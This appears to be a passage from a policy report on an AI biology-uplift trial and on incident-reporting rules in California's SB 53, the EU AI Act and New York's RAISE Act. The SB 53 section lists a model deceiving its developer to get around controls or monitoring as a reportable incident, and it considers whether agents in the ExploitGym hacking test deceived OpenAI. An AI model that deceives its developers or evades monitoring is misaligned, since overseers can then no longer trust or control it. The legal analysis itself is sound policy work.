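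Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or been a slight hindrance.

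This is the kind of evidence Kapoor and colleagues had asked for, because the internet group shows what people could do without AI. It also shows why a model's test scores can exaggerate the danger. The models did well on written biology tests, but they often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, and beginners may not have been able to recognize the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

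But the models dated from mid-2025, and the newest ones arrived in August, when the trial was nearly over. Hong and colleagues mention that a later specialized system, Biomni Lab, makes significantly fewer errors in sequence analysis, which was one of the main things holding participants back. Better models might therefore help beginners much more, or they might make little difference if manual skill is the real obstacle. Only a new trial could settle this. People are also getting better at using AI, and the participants had only four hours of training in it.

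The trial differed from a real attack in other ways. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder. But they had limited time and could not ask another person for help, as a real attacker might. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

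According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make such weapons. The trial is not strong evidence that those precautions were excessive, but it is evidence against any claim that the models of that time could turn most beginners into capable virologists.

### Where laws draw the line

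For incident reporting, the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. Both this definition and the OECD's definition of an incident leave out near misses.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is narrower than the bill Newsom vetoed. A July 2025 California State Assembly analysis called it a "light-touch approach" that requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but sets no specific standards for doing so. It is therefore mostly a process rule of the kind Casper and colleagues recommend. The text published by Counsel Stack lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report.

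| Event | Must it have caused harm? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes real | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but the event must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

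The bar for a catastrophic risk is high, at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more events. Amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post, says these are the incidents involving model weights and loss of control.

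The amendment spares developers from reporting minor breaches, but it also excludes some serious ones. If criminals stole the weights of a model that could break into well-protected networks, the theft would not count under the first category until somebody was injured or killed, and by then the thieves could have copied the weights many times.

The fourth category covers an event that causes no harm, but only if it happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". This exclusion is sensible, since developers would otherwise have to report their own successful tests and might run fewer of them. A test of whether a model deceives its developer is clearly excluded. But ExploitGym was a test of hacking, so if agents deceived OpenAI during it, a lawyer could argue that the test was not designed to elicit "this behavior" and that the exclusion does not apply.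 Even then, the breach of Hugging Face would count only if it involved deception aimed at OpenAI's controls or monitoring and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature set an earlier threshold in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version counted an event such as the theft of a model's weights as a "safety incident" even if nobody had been harmed, as long as the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law, so the June text is not a reliable guide to the final one.

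California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which publishes an anonymized summary each year. LawAI notes that the public may not be able to see the reports themselves. Officials could therefore learn about a near miss long before outsiders do. A researcher without access to the reports may also be unable to tell whether the press has already covered an event in the summary.
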